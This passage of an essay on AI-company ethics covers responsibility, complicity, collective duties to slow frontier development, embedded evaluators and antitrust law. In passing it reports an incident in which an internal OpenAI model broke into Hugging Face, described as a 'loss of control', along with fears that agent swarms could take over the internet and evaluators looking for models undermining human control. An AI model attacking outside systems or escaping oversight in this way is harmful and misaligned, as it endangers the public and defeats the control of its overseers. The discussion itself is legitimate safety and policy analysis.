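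Coxon believes that warnings like the Hugging Face break-in have made it more realistic for American companies to agree on a pace of development. He is less hopeful about a worldwide race, and says that preventing one may require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ends by asking other researchers whether they would start training a superintelligent system without rigorously understanding its mind. He also asks whether they should stay quiet because it is happening anyway, or use this moment to demand different conditions.

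Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports that Coxon considers Anthropic's efforts sincere, but thinks no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses people unless governments step in or everyone slows down together. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* describes an interview in which he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He feared what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". In terms of the break-even condition, he was warning that Anthropic's own risk would rise as competition intensified, whatever it was when he left.

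Colleagues who stayed mostly agreed with Coxon. Some called the thread "broadly accurate", paddo reports. According to Stanciuc, Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company was doing its best but was not clearly on track to solve alignment. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* adds that he is worried about later models that repeatedly improve themselves. Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

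paddo concludes that the disagreement was never about the facts. I think it was, at least partly. Coxon and Amodei agree about the danger, but they have differed over whether people can slow AI down, which is a question of fact. In January Amodei had called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". In July he signed a statement that society might need a way to buy time, and four days after Coxon resigned he published his own proposals for slowing down. Each of those steps brought him closer to Coxon. They also weakened his own case for taking part, because in January it had rested largely on there being no alternative.

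## How the duties fall on companies, leaders, staff and the industry

When a frontier developer has a duty to warn the public or hold back a model, one of its thousands of staff has to write the warning or cancel the launch. If nobody in particular has that job, the company's duty may not be carried out.

### Whether a company can owe anything

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He blamed a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. The courts have not decided whether he is right, but his complaint is against the company, and no single engineer is responsible for a company's culture.

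The American philosopher Peter French defended this way of talking in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). Every company has rules about who decides what and which decisions count as its own. French argued that when a committee follows those rules and releases a product, the company has released it, for the company's reasons. Members may have voted for the release to get a bonus or please a boss, but those were not the company's reasons.

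Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a further argument in *Group Agency* (2011), which is that a group can reach a conclusion most of its members reject. Suppose that three directors may release a model only if its safeguards work and its monitoring would catch misuse:

| | Do the safeguards work? | Would monitoring catch misuse? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First director** | Yes | No | No |
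| **Second director** | No | Yes | No |
| **Third director** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote directly on releasing the model, they will vote two to one against it. If they vote on each of the two questions separately and follow the results, they will release it. A company that has to give consistent reasons for its decisions may well choose the second method, and it will then hold a view that most of its directors don't share. List and Pettit conclude that an organisation can bear responsibility if it can form such judgments, understand what is at stake and control what it does.

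Manuel Velasquez, an American business ethicist, denied this in 1983. He argued that people are morally responsible only for acts they carry out with their own bodies, and a company acts only through other people's. He also objected to the effects of blaming companies. A fine falls on shareholders and staff who may have known nothing about the wrongdoing, while the manager at fault may keep his job.

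That second point is a good reason to look beyond the company, but not much of a reason to leave it out. A company's promises and debts remain after the people who made them leave. If all of Anthropic's founders left tomorrow, Anthropic would still owe the authors their $1.5 billion, and no former employee could pay it. Velasquez could say that whoever runs the company next must see that it pays, but in practice that is nearly the same as saying the company owes the money.

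### The problem of many hands

On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. It capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The man who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer who should have checked them had gone to the bridge. The captain couldn't see the doors and assumed they were shut, and managers ashore had turned down requests for a warning light. The official inquiry found fault at every level of the company. But the company's prosecution for manslaughter collapsed in 1990 because the evidence did not show that anyone senior enough to represent it was personally guilty.

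The American political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials. So many people contribute to a decision that nobody seems answerable for it. Thompson wanted to judge each person by what they had contributed and whether they had acted knowingly and freely. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because a leader may have known little, and blaming everyone equally, because that obscures who did the most wrong. He gave little weight to the excuse that another official would have done the same.

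A dangerous AI model could reach the public much as the ferry reached open water. The testers might get two days for a job that needs two weeks. The manager who set the launch date never hears that they needed more time, and the chief executive reads in a summary that testing is complete.

Finding out afterwards who did what may be harder than it was at Zeebrugge, because AI systems now do so much of the work. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that there was so much material they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

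Companies can prevent some of this confusion by assigning responsibility beforehand. They can name one person who must approve each risky training run or release, keep a record of what that person knew, and give somebody else the power to refuse. Leaders who neglect to do this are to blame for that failure, even if they could not have foreseen the particular accident that follows.

### Four people behind one model

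Suppose a company sells a new model that it can't show is safe. If that is wrong, people who didn't make the decision may share in the wrong.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor, and Robert Goodin judge a person's complicity by how much they contributed, how essential the contribution was, what they knew or should have known, and whether they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Someone who couldn't have known what was going on isn't to blame, however useful they were. Sharing the purpose makes a person more to blame than their contribution alone would suggest. They also count a contribution as essential if it would have been needed in some realistic course of events, even if it turned out not to be. So an engineer can be complicit even if the company could have replaced her.

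The chief executive is usually more than complicit, because he makes the decision, and a leader who keeps that power can't later spread the blame among his advisers. William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's safety teams for three years, says that under the company's rules for dangerous models, a safety group would advise on whether a model was fit to release, but the chief executive was the main decision-maker and could overrule it.

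A pretraining researcher, like Jacob Coxon before he resigned, makes the model more capable and therefore more dangerous. She can't easily plead ignorance when senior colleagues have put the chance of human extinction above 10%. She shares the company's purpose of building the most capable model it can, and doing that without adequate precautions is wrong even though no one at the company wants a catastrophe. If she has argued for those precautions, she shares less of that purpose than a colleague who wanted to launch sooner.

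The safety researcher is harder to judge. Her work makes the model less likely to hurt anyone, but may also make it safe enough to sell, and her reputation may reassure customers and politicians. Lepora and Goodin discuss a similar problem that aid workers faced in 1994, when people who had carried out the Rwandan genocide controlled refugee camps in what was then Zaire. The food and medicine saved refugees but also sustained the killers. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières pulled out, while other sections stayed for a time. An aid worker could be complicit and still be right to stay, if enough innocent people would have died had she left. A safety researcher has good reason to stay as long as the company acts on what she finds. If it ignores her findings and launches anyway, she is mostly helping it look trustworthy.

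Investors vary most in how much they contribute to a company and influence it. Somebody who put $1,000 into Anthropic's share offering supplied about one part in 81 million of the money it raised. Somebody who bought the same shares a week later paid another investor and gave the company nothing directly. A fund that invests billions before a company has any revenue may determine whether the company exists. Large investors can also influence what a company does, as OpenAI's did when they pressed for Sam Altman's return in 2023. Anthropic warned investors of the risks in its prospectus, so its new shareholders cannot claim they were not told.

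### Rotblat left and Saunders set conditions

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Hitler would get one first. He thought the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Hitler from using his. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled learning late in 1944 that Germany had given up its own bomb project. He asked to go home and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience.

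Rotblat wrote that some of the people who stayed were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. But he thought most of them had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

Leaving the Manhattan Project kept Joseph Rotblat from contributing further to something he thought wrong, but it didn't delay the bomb. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going, so he could hardly have persuaded any of them to follow, whereas Coxon could explain his reasons on the day he left. It took Rotblat years of public work to make any difference to nuclear weapons. He helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

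Rotblat had joined the Manhattan Project for one specific reason, which made it much easier to notice when it no longer applied. Saunders, who sometimes imagined himself as a nuclear physicist in the 1940s, turned this into advice for AI researchers. He suggests writing down the conditions under which you would stop racing, such as having a comfortable lead. He also warns against racing "your own shadow", which means hurrying to beat a rival without checking how close the rival is.

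His other principles include:

- Seek the broadest legitimate authority you can for a risky decision, and always involve people who have no money or power at stake.
- Don't impose serious risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Benefits 1.1 times the costs aren't enough, because the estimates could easily be wrong by more than that. Ten times might be.
- Try negotiation before racing, even if it seems unlikely to work, because it's cheap by comparison.
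- Notice when you can no longer keep to your principles. The safest choice then is usually to leave.

Saunders himself stayed for a while and argued, which did some good. When OpenAI was drafting its rules, a senior executive asked whether staff couldn't imagine wanting to release a model at the most dangerous level. Saunders and several colleagues pressed OpenAI to promise not to release such models until it had reduced the risk, and it did. But he felt the company's leaders were ignoring his other proposals, and after the failed dismissal of Altman he lost trust in them and resigned.

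Staying on conditions works only if staff can speak up without ruining themselves. Saunders says that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which criticising the company could cost them millions of dollars in shares they had already earned. OpenAI withdrew these terms after they became public. In October 2026 it dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside safety evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, a company that wants its staff to share responsibility for safety has to make clear beforehand what they may tell evaluators.

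### The duty to make stopping possible

Even a chief executive with a perfect conscience may believe that stopping alone would only hand the lead to somebody worse. If he is right, he may have no duty to stop alone. But he can still have a duty to change the situation that makes stopping alone useless:

1. Several developers are together imposing a danger that nobody should impose.
2. None of them can remove it by stopping alone.
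3. They could remove it, or greatly reduce it, by an agreement that bound them all.
4. People who can prevent a grave wrong only by acting together must each help to bring about joint action.
5. So each developer must help to create such an agreement.

The philosopher Stephanie Collins calls this kind of obligation a collectivisation duty. Each person has it separately, even before there is any group that could act. Premise 4 is also why it is wrong for ten strong swimmers to stand on a beach waiting for one another while someone drowns.

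A developer could satisfy this duty too easily, by calling for an agreement in every speech while racing as before. So the duty has to be more definite, starting with public support for limits that would bind the developer itself. The developer has to say what the limit should be and when it would accept it. Any company can offer to stop if named rivals stop too and inspectors confirm it. If the rivals refuse, the company has lost almost nothing by offering, so distrusting them is no excuse for not making the offer.

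The developer also has to accept verification. In the earlier example where the winner takes the whole market, racing scores 4 more than pausing if the other company races, and 2 more if it pauses. Pausing becomes the better choice, whatever the other company does, if the expected penalty for racing is more than 4. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty must be more than 8. If they catch only one in ten, it must be more than 40, ten times the most a company could gain by choosing to race, and no realistic punishment is that large.

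Finally, each developer must be ready to bear a fair share of the burden. Equal shares wouldn't always be fair, since a six-month delay that a company with large reserves could easily withstand could bankrupt a small one. The companies that have gained most from the race and done most to start it should give up more. No developer may insist that all the others go first.

### What the companies did in 2026

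In an open letter published on 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", AI company staff asked Washington to help develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers included senior executives. It was useful for so many staff from competing companies to sign the same text, because each company's employees could see that they were not alone. But the signers asked for the means of slowing down in case society needed them. They set no limit and did not commit anyone to giving anything up.

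According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that month that "we may have to pace" AI development so that society had time to adapt. In a prisoner's dilemma, like that of the two companies in the example, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. If the AI companies are in this situation, goodwill won't be enough to slow them down.

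Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September was more specific. He had two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, and proposed three steps:

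- Each company would admit independent evaluators with access like an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help.
- Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the problem of checking it.

Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk supported Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not have helped Hugging Face, because the model that attacked it was still internal to OpenAI.

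Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in keeping the promise. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access broadly similar to that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its findings without approval, apart from limited redactions for things like customer data.

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Six people from one of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that its models try to undermine human control. But OpenAI can withhold information to protect its intellectual property, and it chooses which staff they may speak to. Another evaluator, Transluce, has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry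 it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, criticised the programme more harshly.

The programme is still worth having. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly describe the limits on its work, so readers should at least learn what Apollo couldn't check. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems the fairest verdict, and OpenAI still has to meet the pledge.

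There has been less progress on limits. On 30 November Amodei published five principles for a law on frontier AI. They include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a better one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic's own trial rule sets a wait of 14 days. It isn't hypocritical for a company to do less alone than it would accept under a law that also binds its rivals, provided it really wants the law. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which is a real sacrifice. OpenAI's pauses were sacrifices too, but they mostly followed failures of its own systems, so they were part of the ordinary care it already owed.

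OpenAI has made one useful contribution to a future agreement to slow AI progress, which would need a way to measure that progress. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that the company published figures on how its models' perplexity has changed over time and suggested using perplexity as a measure for pacing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is easy to calculate, but it would miss abilities that a model gains from later training, and companies would need to test their models on the same text.

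No leading developer has yet made the full conditional offer. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone who mattered. His answer would show how much of his objection is about China and how much is about pausing itself. He could honestly answer no, since he thinks AI can be built safely and will cure diseases, but then he couldn't cite the race as his main reason for continuing development.

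### Competition law and the charge of building a cartel

An agreement among AI companies to delay their models looks similar to an agreement among rival car makers to sell fewer cars, which would break competition law. Amodei admits that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging", and American lawyers have begun to advise companies on the risk, for example in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

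A good motive may not protect the companies from antitrust law. In the 1970s an American engineers' society forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that the engineers couldn't excuse their ban by arguing that competition was dangerous.

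Competition law still allows developers to do a lot. Sharing a method for testing models carries much less legal risk than agreeing on release dates. A company may slow down by itself, and American law generally lets competitors campaign together for legislation, even if it would restrict competition. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #188* that the White House accord also gave companies the go-ahead to meet and agree on safety standards. But the accord has no legal force, so it can't protect them from a lawsuit by a customer or a state. Congress could pass a narrow exemption for safety agreements that a regulator had approved, and developers that cite competition law as an obstacle should be asking for one.

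The law exists for a good reason, as critics of pacing have noticed. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would stifle new companies because only rich ones could afford to comply. It also questions the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but one of its funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous and that nothing about it is inevitable, but he wants governments to set the rules because money drives a company's choices.

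All of these critics have a point that the proposal would benefit Anthropic, which was ahead when it made the proposal and would keep its lead if every company slowed down by the same amount. But a rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still be right, and what the rule would do matters more than who benefits. Limits that apply only to the most capable models would not affect most start-ups. They would first restrict Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models create most of the danger, and a cartel would be unlikely to choose limits that restrict its own members first.

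The evaluators need a better system of funding. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation, and acknowledges that there is no settled system for paying evaluators. A firm with that much at stake in the partnership has a reason to stay on good terms with the company it inspects. If every frontier developer paid a levy into a fund that a regulator controls, evaluators could report problems without risking their next contract.
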